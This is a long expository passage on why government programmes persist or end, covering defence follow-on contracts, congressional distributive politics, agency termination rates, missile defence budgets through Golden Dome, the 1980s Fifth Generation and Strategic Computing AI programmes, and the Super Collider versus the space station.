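In 1972 James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, published an explanation based on aerospace production lines. He updated it in testimony to Congress, printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). Officially, a military service decides which weapon it needs, invites companies to submit designs and chooses the most cost-effective. Kurth thought another rule, which he called the *follow-on imperative*, predicted the results better. Under this rule, a major production line that is about to run out of work receives a new contract, usually for a system that is technically superior to the old one but similar in structure.

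Kurth argued that officers see a large production line as a national resource, and that few lines can make any given type of weapon. He counted only three companies able to build large bombers. If one closed, the Pentagon would lose a supplier that might take years to replace. The company's managers, workers and bankers also want the contract, and a product similar to the last one disrupts the factory least.

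He tested the rule by listing nine production lines and charting when each major system entered and left development or production between 1960 and 1977. These are some of his cases.

| Production line | Work ending | Work beginning |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber, 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, development, 1962 |
| Douglas | Nike Zeus anti-missile missile, 1965 | Spartan anti-missile missile, development, 1965 |
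| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, production, 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III missile, production, 1968 |
| Lockheed, California | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon missile, production, 1968 |
| Lockheed, Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A transport, production, 1968 |
| Rockwell | Apollo, 1972 | Space shuttle, development, 1972 |
| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15 fighter, production, 1973 |

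By Kurth's count, the rule could explain both the producer and the type of product in 15 of 17 major contracts. One objection is that a company that has just built a good missile is likely to submit the best design for the next one. Kurth replied with three awards in which higher officials had overruled the board that judged the designs, which had preferred a different company on technical grounds. General Dynamics got the F-111 and Lockheed got the C-5A, though the board had chosen Boeing for both. North American got the Apollo spacecraft, for which the board had chosen Martin.

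These three cases are the best part of his evidence, because they separate a company's need for work from the quality of its design. But the government kept the boards' choices in other competitions secret, so nobody can say how often officials overruled a board for some other reason. Kurth also matched contracts generously, counting the B-1 bomber as a follow-on to the B-70 although it began six years after the B-70 ended. And he did not estimate how many matches ordinary replacement would produce. An air force that buys a transport aircraft for several years and then needs a better one will produce much the same pattern even if no one worries about keeping the factory busy.

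Kurth's theory is easier to judge because it made forecasts. In 1977 he told Congress that four production lines were about to run out of work, and he expected strong pressure to give Boeing either a new long-range missile or the cruise missile. Boeing won the air-launched cruise missile in 1980. President Carter had cancelled Rockwell's B-1, but President Reagan revived it in 1981, and Lockheed's Georgia plant soon began work on a new version of the C-5. Only Vought received no major aircraft to replace its old one. Three out of four is a good result for the theory, but Reagan was buying more of almost everything, so many companies would have received new work anyway.

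### Counting votes by district

Kurth noted that six of the nine lines were in California, Texas and New York, which carried great weight in presidential elections. Members of Congress, by contrast, each answer to one state or district. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) built a theory of distributive politics on this fact in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. A legislator whose constituents earn wages from a project counts at least some of those wages as a benefit, whereas an economist counts them as a cost. The legislator's district also pays only a small share of the taxes, about 1/435 for an average House seat. Members therefore favour larger projects than is best for the country as a whole.

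A hypothetical programme costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to the nation. If taxes and benefits are spread equally across all 435 districts, each pays $23.0 million and gains $13.8 million, a loss of $9.2 million. Without contracts, every member should vote no. If 260 districts receive contracts of $38.5 million each, a member from one of them gains from a yes vote when the contract's local benefit exceeds $9.2 million. That is about 24% of the contract money, so the member can gain even if most of the money goes to suppliers elsewhere or to workers who would have found other jobs. If this holds in all 260 districts, the programme passes by 260 to 175, although the country loses $4 billion.

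If *n* districts receive contracts, members must count at least (*n* ÷ 435) × (1 − 6 ÷ 10) of the contract money as local benefit. The last column of the table assumes they count 30%.

| Districts with contracts | Contract money per district | Share that must count as benefit | Net gain per contract district at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100.0 million | 9% | $20.8 million |
| 218 | $45.9 million | 20% | $4.6 million |
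| 260 | $38.5 million | 24% | $2.3 million |
| 435 | $23.0 million | 40% | −$2.3 million |

A programme's managers have to choose between many lukewarm supporters and a few committed ones. If 100 districts get contracts, their members will fight hard for the programme, but it will lose by 335 votes to 100. With contracts in 218 districts it passes, but one defection defeats it. With 260 it can lose 42 supporters and still pass, but each supporter has only half as much to gain as in the coalition of 218 and might give the programme up for something better. If every district gets a contract, the money is spread so thinly that members must count 40% of it as benefit before any of them gains.

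They can partly avoid this choice by combining programmes in one bill. Suppose a second, equally wasteful programme sends its contracts to 118 other districts. If members count 30% of contract money as a benefit, the bill gives each district in the first group a net gain of $11.6 million and each in the second group $7.0 million. It passes with 218 votes, and the country now loses $8 billion. Appropriations bills make such bargains easy because they fund many programmes at once.

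Many models of legislatures still predict coalitions of barely more than half, because every extra member reduces the others' shares. Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, set out to explain why Congress often spreads benefits more widely. Members do not know whether they will be in the winning half. Suppose each district has a project worth *b* to its member, and all districts share its cost *c*. If only half the projects pass, a member has about an even chance of receiving *b* and pays about half of *c* in taxes, so the expected gain is (*b* − *c*) ÷ 2. If all the projects pass, the gain is a certain *b* − *c*. As long as members think their own projects are worth the cost, they do better under a custom of including everyone.

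The theory fits Clinch River, which once survived in the Senate by a single vote, but it explains Apollo less well, because Apollo's contractors employed people across the country and still could not stop the cuts. Votes depend on parties, presidents and public mood as well as on contracts. The model also leaves out time. Once the government has spent $4 billion on the invented programme, finishing it costs $6 billion and yields $6 billion of value. From then on, a legislator who cares only about the national interest should vote to continue, even though starting was a mistake, provided the total estimate stays at $10 billion. At Clinch River the estimated cost rose for most of the project's life, so finishing it never became as good value as supporters had hoped.

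Distributive politics also casts doubt on one of Kurth's remedies, which was to have several companies share each major weapon. He reasoned that ending a contract would then not devastate one region, so Congress could cut it more easily. He was probably right that each member would care less about a shared contract, but more members would have a reason to vote to protect it, as the district model predicts.

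### Six technology programmes

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six federal attempts to develop technology with commercial uses: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, told the journalist Anne Michaud that only the satellites had been worth the money, though she also considered solar cells a technical success. She called the other four failures. Her standard was fair. A government can reasonably spend money to find out whether a technology works, but these four programmes carried on in the same form after theirs had been found not to work.

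Their explanation is based on the difference between research and construction. Research is fairly cheap and employs few people, so few legislators care whether it continues. A demonstration plant or a fleet of spacecraft needs a site, large contracts and suppliers in many states. Private companies also invest in it, and, as Noll later put it, cancellation then brings lost jobs and failed investments for which voters can blame particular politicians. The best time to stop is before construction, when the research results are available but the coalition supporting the programme is still small. Politicians have reasons to hurry into construction, because voters notice buildings and jobs sooner than knowledge.

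Scientists and managers also learn that larger projects are more likely to last. Cohen told Michaud that people with small projects do not expect to last long, so they seek security by letting a project grow into "a monster in its own right". This growth can hurt the research the project was meant to serve. As Clinch River's costs rose, the government cut other breeder research, which might have been useful if the country had returned to breeder reactors.

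The same politics can end good programmes. A sensible way to develop an uncertain technology is to pay for several approaches and drop those that do worst, but dropping them makes a politician directly responsible for a company's failure. Noll writes that the satellite and solar programmes used several approaches and were doing well in the 1970s, but that the government cancelled both too early, when their success began to create losers.

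The main weakness of the theory is that, by the time the book appeared, the government had ended or abandoned five of the six programmes, leaving only the shuttle. Congress had stopped the supersonic airliner in 1971, although Boeing badly wanted the work. Cohen herself said that funding for alternative energy "dropped like a rock" once oil became cheap. Construction money seems to delay a programme's end, sometimes by several expensive years, but a change in the price of oil or in public concern can still end the programme.

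A few years later the end of the Cold War tested the wider coalition behind federal research. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, reported that federal research spending had fallen in real terms since 1987. Government laboratories were looking for a new role and had begun to market their skills to industry, with the new justification that this would help American companies compete. One Pentagon programme of this kind, for technologies with both military and civilian uses, had $575 million for fiscal 1994. Congress reserved more than a quarter of the money for projects its members had picked, many of them in California. The programme's head persuaded Congress to drop the requirement by paying for the same projects from other funds.

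Cohen and Noll predicted that competitiveness would not replace the Cold War as a reason to fund research. They were right about that, but too pessimistic about total funding. Noll's later figures show that non-defence research grew by 16% in real terms between 1993 and 2001. Health research accounted for all of this growth, while other non-defence research shrank. Health's share of federal research spending rose from 15% to 23%.

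### How often agencies end

Kurth, Cohen and Noll studied programmes that had attracted attention, often because they were expensive or hard to cancel. Political scientists who counted whole populations of government agencies reached different conclusions, though they disagreed with each other at first.

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organisations within US cabinet departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 (15%) had gone by 1973, or about 0.3% a year. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method could not detect any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so it missed many of the shortest-lived agencies. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be less secure than those inside a department.

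David Lewis, a political scientist then at the College of William and Mary, listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended. He gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Bureaucratic Deaths*, noted. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. If that rate were constant, half of all new agencies would end within about 18 years.

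Lewis then estimated how different circumstances changed the risk. His model starts with a basic yearly risk that depends on the agency's age and multiplies that risk by a factor for each circumstance.

| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| Designed to be temporary | 3.7 times |
| Country at war | 2.6 times |
| President and Congress of the same party | 2.0 times |
| President from the party opposed to the founding president's | 1.7 times |
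| Created by Congress instead of by executive order | 0.5 times |
| Has its own line in the budget | 0.9 times, too close to 1 to be sure of any effect |

An agency is in the greatest political danger when its opponents control both the White House and Congress, which more than triples the risk. This supports the view that agencies survive because a coalition protects them, and suggests that the protection lasts only while the coalition holds some power. The weak result for budget lines is more surprising, because Lewis used them to measure size, and most theories of self-sustaining budgets imply that large agencies are safer. However, having a line in the budget is a very crude measure of size, since it puts a small commission in the same category as NASA.

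In Britain too, an agency's survival seems to depend more on politics than on performance. *The Politics of Agency Death* studied executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to abolish those their predecessors had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than those that met them.

An agency can also last without any interest group to defend it. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out that abolishing an agency is hard to reverse and that replacing it is costly. A politician who is unsure whether an agency has failed or had bad luck may sensibly wait for more evidence, which to an outsider looks the same as capture by an interest group.

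The US government usually continues an agency's work after abolishing the agency. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die and found that the US federal government had the highest rates on average, above those of private companies. But when a company fails, its work usually stops, at least for its owners. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board took over its remaining duties. Less often, the work ended too, as when Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions the same year.

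Lewis also left out research institutions, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. By his definition, the Atomic Energy Commission and the agency that took over its research both ended in the 1970s, but Los Alamos, which had worked for both, continued.

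## Missile defence and the first state AI programmes, from 1982

In the early 1980s the American and Japanese governments began three research programmes with goals at least a decade away. The US Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to protect the country from nuclear missiles. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative were meant to produce computers that could reason. Both AI programmes had ended by the mid-1990s, but missile defence continued and has received record sums since 2025.

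### A shield against missiles

In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), President Reagan asked the country's scientists for a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight and so make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that this would probably take decades, so no failure in the programme's first ten years could show that it had missed its goal.

A long-range missile is most exposed in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines are burning brightly and it still carries all its warheads. The warheads then coast through space among decoys such as balloons, which move just like warheads because there is no air to slow lighter objects. Many supporters therefore hoped to attack missiles in the boost phase with lasers or particle beams, which can cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly.

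The American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, set up a study group on these beam weapons. Its report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987), compared what each type had achieved with what a national missile defence would need.

| Type of laser | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (hydrogen fluoride) | 200 kilowatts | at least 20 megawatts | 100 times |
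| Chemical (iodine) | 5 kilowatts | at least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer (ultraviolet pulses) | 10 kilojoules a pulse | at least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron, infrared | 1 megawatt peak | 0.1–1 million megawatts peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The group thought it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to make an informed decision on whether such weapons could work. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union could add decoys, redesign its missiles or attack the weapons in orbit, and that these steps might be easier and cheaper than building the defence.

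Supporters objected mainly to the timescale. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the group had not substantiated its ten-year estimate. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos wrote a more optimistic 70-page paper and argued the point with the group's leaders in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987). The physicists have turned out to be right about beams, since no system the United States has deployed against long-range missiles uses one. But their study did not cover interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, which the programme's managers already favoured for early use. It therefore could not show that missile defence as a whole was impossible, and the programme's funding rose in each of the next three years.

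### The budget under three agencies

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization ran the work until 1993, the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization from 1994 to 2001, and the Missile Defense Agency from 2002. The figures below are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated |
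|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2001 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2002 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2003 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2004 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2005 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2006 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2007 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2008 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2009 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2010 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
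| 1995 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2011 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 1996 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2012 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| 1997 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2013 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 1998 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2014 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 1999 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2015 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 2000 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2016 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

The goal became much smaller after the Cold War. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards stopping a limited strike of up to about 200 warheads. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave priority to stopping shorter-range missiles, like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The smaller goal led to a smaller budget, and by fiscal 1995 the appropriation was 30% below its 1990 level, or about 40% after inflation.

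The recovery had a lot to do with party politics. Between fiscal 1985 and 1993, Republican presidents asked for $39.7 billion for missile defence, and Congress, where Democrats held the House throughout, gave them $29.5 billion. An earlier Missile Defense Agency table, which records the party controlling each chamber, shows the pattern reversing in fiscal 1996, the first budget after Republicans won both. Over the next three years, President Clinton asked for $8.3 billion and Congress gave him $10.9 billion.

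The largest increase came in fiscal 2002, under President George W. Bush. He also withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had largely confined national missile defence to research. The first interceptors meant to protect the United States itself entered service in 2004.

Fielding equipment changed how the agency spent its money. *MDA and the Color of Money*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that research, development and testing fell from 96.7% of the agency's budget in 2007 to 67.4% in 2014. Some of the drop was bookkeeping, because a 2008 law stopped the agency from paying for construction and purchases out of its research account. But the agency was also buying more interceptors and radars, and the armed services had not taken over the cost as planned. The total budget also fell by 23% in real terms between 2007 and 2016, which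 reduced research funding further.

### The case for a partial defence

Supporters argue that missile defence is worth having even if it falls short of Reagan's goal. A system that Russia could overwhelm might still stop a few missiles from North Korea, and an attacker who expects some missiles to fail has less reason to fire them. CSIS counted nearly 30 countries with ballistic missiles. It also argues that the United States could not have deployed anything in 2004 without the research of the previous two decades, when the treaty prevented deployment and critics could call the work pointless.

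In 2014 the heads of the Army and Navy wrote that commanders wanted more missile defence than their services could supply. Patriot and THAAD interceptors defend cities and bases against shorter-range missiles. Army Times (2026) reported that the United States has since sent a great many of them to the war with Iran and now has to replenish its stocks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $32 billion for more interceptors.

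This is strong evidence that the shorter-range systems are useful, and legislators would probably start buying them today if they did not already exist. It is much weaker evidence for the usefulness of defending the whole country against long-range missiles. The interceptors deployed in 2004 have never faced a real attack, and they have hit their targets in only just over half of their tests.

### Golden Dome

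In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in the boost phase. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, later raised the estimate to $185 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the cost far higher in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), at $1.2 trillion to build such a system and run it for 20 years. The administration had not published its design, so CBO priced its own design, which fitted the president's order. The real programme may be much smaller.

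Most of the difference comes from the interceptors in orbit, and SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains why. To reach a missile within a few minutes, an interceptor must already be nearby, in an orbit only 300–500 kilometres up. But satellites in low orbits circle the Earth quickly, so at any moment most are over the wrong place. CBO calculated that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. This layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles, and an adversary could build more missiles for far less.

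Air resistance would also bring each satellite down after about five years. To keep 7,800 in orbit, the government would have to buy about 1,560 a year. At $22 million each, these would cost $34 billion, more than three times the Missile Defense Agency's largest appropriation before 2017. A company with that contract would always have satellites to build, so it would not need the follow-on programmes that other weapons makers have depended on.

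Even the system CBO costed could not do what Reagan wanted. According to WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects*, it could engage a full attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but a full Russian or Chinese attack would probably overwhelm it.

Congress provided $24.4 billion for Golden Dome through the reconciliation law of July 2025. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds* reported in January 2026 that the fiscal 2026 defence bill included about $13.4 billion more. Appropriators from both chambers complained that they had too little information to oversee the programme, and ordered the Pentagon to send them a spending plan.

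For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion, but put only $400 million of it in the regular budget and sought the rest through another reconciliation law, which has not passed. In August Guetlein told a conference in Alabama that a stopgap spending bill would not help him, because he had almost no regular budget for it to continue. Without new money, he said, "there is no Golden Dome because there is no funding". Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) reports that he then asked the audience, mostly from the defence industry, to tell their representatives what they thought. Managers of useful programmes make such appeals too, but they rarely call on their contractors so openly.

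MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported in June that the House committee had approved only the $400 million, along with $12.5 billion for the Missile Defense Agency's programmes. In November the Senate committee put $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into its annual bill, about $8.1 billion less than the administration's total. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, the Senate committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success. Neither bill had become law by early December. If the Senate's version does, Golden Dome will get less money than the president wanted, but its funding will be more secure because it will come through the annual bill rather than reconciliation.

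### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then increasingly dense chips. The fifth was to reason from stored knowledge, and its planners spoke of machines that would translate languages, understand speech and answer questions. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. It began with about 40 researchers, most of them on loan from eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. The government spent about ¥54 billion in all, roughly $400 million.

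Fuchi's group chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. From the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and a rule defining grandparents, the computer can infer that Aiko is Chie's grandmother. Computers of the time made perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion by running many processors at once.

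ICOT built working machines with up to 512 processors, which reached the lower end of that range, and a programming language to run on them. But it gave up most of the work on speech, images and translation. The main obstacle was that nobody could write enough rules to describe ordinary language or sight, and faster inference did not solve this. The companies also saw little to sell. By the late 1980s cheap general-purpose workstations ran most programs well enough, and they got faster every year without help from the project.

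The ministry ended the main project on schedule in 1992, released the software for free, and paid for two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary computers. It had already begun a different programme, Real World Computing, which relied less on logic.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's project helped to prompt its American counterpart. Robert Kahn ran the computing office of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research. In September 1982 he proposed spending about $700 million over six years on chips, computer design and AI, citing competition with Japan. By May 1983 he was citing competition with the Soviet Union instead.

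Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) is a history of the programme based on interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman complete access to its files. They describe a disagreement that Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, never settled. Kahn wanted to improve the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for definite products with deadlines, so the plan promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. By 1987 the programme supported 153 projects at 91 universities, companies and other institutions.

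DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, but never as fast as planned. The plan called for $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million a year after that. DARPA spent $68 million in 1985, about $104 million in 1986 and $102 million in 1987, and spending peaked at $132 million in 1988.

Missile defence was partly responsible for the shortfall. In December 1985 Reagan signed a law that required automatic cuts to reduce the deficit. He exempted the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defence programmes had to absorb its share of the cuts. Together with an earlier cut by Congress, this reduced the computing office's Strategic Computing budget for 1986 by almost a third. Carnegie Mellon University got one self-driving vehicle instead of five, and DARPA stopped work on several new computer designs. Stephen Squires, who managed that part of the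 programme, saved other designs by offering to help the missile defence office with its computing. By fiscal 1992 the office had given him $209 million in return. DARPA's directors also favoured other projects, including an aircraft meant to fly to the edge of space. It received $100 million in 1987, almost as much as all of Strategic Computing.

The results were mixed. The Navy's planning system did in 90 minutes what took the Pacific Fleet's staff about 15 hours, and officers used it routinely. Speech recognition met or exceeded the plan's targets. DARPA cancelled the Army vehicle and the pilot's assistant, largely because computer vision and general-purpose reasoning programs had made too little progress. The plan had assumed that each layer of technology would be ready when the next one needed it. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected with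 one another.

By the late 1980s DARPA knew that it would not achieve machine intelligence. Squires considered a second Strategic Computing programme, but the agency redirected the work towards very fast computers for scientific calculation, under the name of high performance computing. For a time, the work was still funded under the old budget heading. Roland and Shiman are struck by how quietly this happened, and Congress never asked for an account of what the $1 billion had achieved.

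### Why missile defence lasted

A continuing threat helped missile defence, partly because its supporters could replace one threat with another. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they pointed to Iraq, then to North Korea and Iran, and later to China and Russia. These threats were real, but the budget did not follow them closely. Congress started adding money in fiscal 1996, almost three years before North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and George W. Bush requested the large increase for 2002 before the attacks of September 2001. The threat used to justify Strategic Computing had also changed, but by 1992 the Soviet Union was gone and Japan's project had ended without overtaking anyone.

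Production contracts do not explain how missile defence survived the 1990s, because the work on defending the country was still research then. They matter more after 2004, when there were interceptors to maintain and manufacturers wanted orders. Even then the budget fell for most of a decade, so contractors were better at keeping the programme going than at making it grow.

The difference in customers explains more. Only governments buy missile defences, so no company was going to make the American programme unnecessary by selling something better to the public. Computer makers did make much of the hardware in both AI programmes unnecessary. DARPA bought its researchers expensive machines designed for AI just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations, which also competed with ICOT's inference machines. But commercial computers could not reason either, and the lack of progress on vision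 and reasoning removed much of the hope that had justified the special machines. A military customer did save some of the American AI work, since the Navy kept the planning system it found useful.

Political support from the top also mattered, most clearly when Reagan protected missile defence from the 1985 cuts but not Strategic Computing. There were only three programmes, and one was far larger than the others, so nobody can say how much each of these causes contributed.

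The contrast is also smaller than it looks from the names. Both American programmes were renamed around 1990 and given easier goals, and many of the same laboratories kept receiving money for computing research. Only ICOT really closed, and its researchers, who were on loan from companies, had jobs to return to, like most of the scientists in Vannevar Bush's wartime research office.

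## Programmes that were cancelled, finished or kept, 1987 to 2026

Missile defence was so much larger than the AI programmes of the 1980s that its size alone might explain why it lasted. Two American science projects make a closer comparison. In one week of June 1993, the House of Representatives voted on whether to end a space station and a particle accelerator. Both had contractors across the country and had far exceeded their first cost estimates. The House kept the station by one vote and rejected the accelerator by 130.

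### The collider and the space station

The Superconducting Super Collider was to occupy a 54-mile ring-shaped tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. Magnets would steer two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions and make them collide so that physicists could study what matter is made of. President Reagan endorsed the collider in 1987. In 1984, he had proposed a space station that would serve as a permanently crewed laboratory.

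| | Super Collider | Space station |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | $4 billion (mid-1980s) | $8 billion (1984) |
| Estimate in 1993 | up to $11 billion | $25 billion |
| House vote, June 1993 | 280 to 150 to end it | 216 to 215 to keep it |
| Next House vote | 282 to 143 to end it (19 October) | 220 to 196 to keep it (28 June) |
| Planned spending per year | $640 million | up to $2.1 billion |
| Foreign partners | very little money | Europe, Japan and Canada, later Russia |

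Leaving inflation aside, the collider's estimated cost had nearly tripled and the station's had slightly more than tripled, even though NASA had made the station smaller, so cost growth does not explain why the House treated the two projects differently. The collider's managers had perhaps done themselves more harm with their promises. According to *Looking Back* (1993), a review by the American Institute of Physics, a senior Energy Department official said in 1989 that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all.

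The geography differed more. In 1987 and 1988, 25 states competed for the collider, so members of Congress from half the states could hope to win it. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described local politicians drawn by the promise of 15,000 jobs. When the Energy Department chose Texas in November 1988, the other 24 states lost their main reason to support the project.

The collider's managers later spread the work widely. By June 1992 they had awarded 19,000 contracts in at least 46 states, worth more than $530 million of the $850 million spent so far, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The average contract, however, was worth only about $28,000. The House voted to end the collider that same month, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 Xavier Becerra, Lucille Roybal-Allard and Maxine Waters, all Los Angeles Democrats, voted to end it even though Californian firms held some of the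 contracts.

The station employed more people in more places. A spokesman for the collider told AIP that his project was big enough to be visible but, unlike the station, did not provide enough jobs to outweigh the case for ending it. Spread evenly over 435 districts, the station's $2.1 billion a year would come to $4.8 million each, against $1.5 million for the collider. Neither project spread its money evenly, but the difference fits the theory of distributive politics, in which legislators abandon a programme when their own stake in it is small. A map of contractors is therefore little help in judging whether a programme is safe unless it also shows how much money each contractor receives.

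Cancelling the station would also have broken agreements with allies, because Europe, Japan and Canada had agreed in 1988 to supply parts of it. Opponents of the collider repeatedly complained that other countries were paying almost nothing towards it, a point that mattered more in the House than in the Senate.

The end of the Cold War removed one reason for both projects, which their supporters had presented partly as proof of American leadership. In September 1993, the Clinton administration gave a new reason for the station by agreeing to build it with Russia. In *Reinventing NASA*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Moore (1994) reported that the plan would restore some of the capability NASA had cut and virtually all of the lost time, within the annual limit of $2.1 billion. He also warned that political tension with Russia could stop the project. The agreement came after the June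 votes, so it cannot explain them, but it probably helped the station later.

President Clinton backed both projects but seems to have worked harder for the station. After the station survived a House vote by one, observers expected as many as a dozen Democrats to withdraw their support when the House voted on its funding five days later. Instead the margin grew to 24, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). In the Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs a Smaller Space Station*, a spokesman for McDonnell Douglas, one of the station's three main contractors, credited the White House. The collider's strongest supporters in the Senate included two Texas Republicans who were loudly attacking Clinton's economic plan. By various accounts, Clinton's efforts for the collider ranged from moderate to none.

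The collider also faced opposition from new members, many of whom had won their seats by promising to cut spending. In the key vote, 81 of the 113 who took part opposed it. Its accounts made it easy to criticise. Energy Department officials struggled to explain why they had no system for tracking the project's spending accurately, and Representative John Dingell called it one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement his committee had seen. Hardly anyone said the physics was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who helped lead the opposition, called it good science that the country could not afford.

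The final vote also exposed a weakness in bundling programmes together, which normally protects them. Senior appropriators kept the collider's critics off the committee reconciling the House and Senate energy bills, then funded the project in full. Members who might have accepted the whole bill resented this, and on 19 October the House sent it back with instructions to remove the collider, as AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) describes. Bundling then worked against the collider. The Senate had supported the project for years, but it passed the revised energy bill by 89 votes to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*.

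By then the project had cost about $2 billion and was roughly one-fifth complete, with 11 miles of tunnel dug. Congress redirected the $640 million meant for the next year's construction to closing the project down. Cohen and Noll had argued that programmes become hard to stop once construction begins. The collider shows that starting construction early is not enough to prevent cancellation if most of the cost still lies ahead.

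Some physicists in other fields had opposed the collider because they thought it would take money from their own work, but its cancellation brought them none. *October 1993*, a history by the American Physical Society, says the main beneficiary was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which American particle physicists then lobbied to join.

The space station became less likely to be cancelled even as its cost rose. In July 1998 the House voted 323 to 109 against ending it, according to Government Executive's *Space station survives House vote* (1998), and the opposition was half what it had been five years earlier. Tim Roemer, the Indiana Democrat who repeatedly proposed ending it, admitted that his side might lose five or ten votes every year, although overruns were mounting and Russia's economic crisis threatened its contribution. Contractors were one reason for the support, but the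 first modules were also months from launch, and the federal deficit that had put the station at risk in 1993 had become a surplus.

### A project that finished

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. Mohsin (2026) points out in *The Science of Moonshots* that the technology did not exist at the start and that many researchers criticised the plan. The project therefore first paid for faster and cheaper ways of reading DNA. Anyone could check its progress from the number of letters read, the number of errors and the cost. By late 2002 its centres could read a letter for less than 9 cents, against a target of 25 cents. The project finished in April 2003, two years early, having spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The sequence still had gaps in regions that the methods of the time could not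 read, but it met the project's standard.

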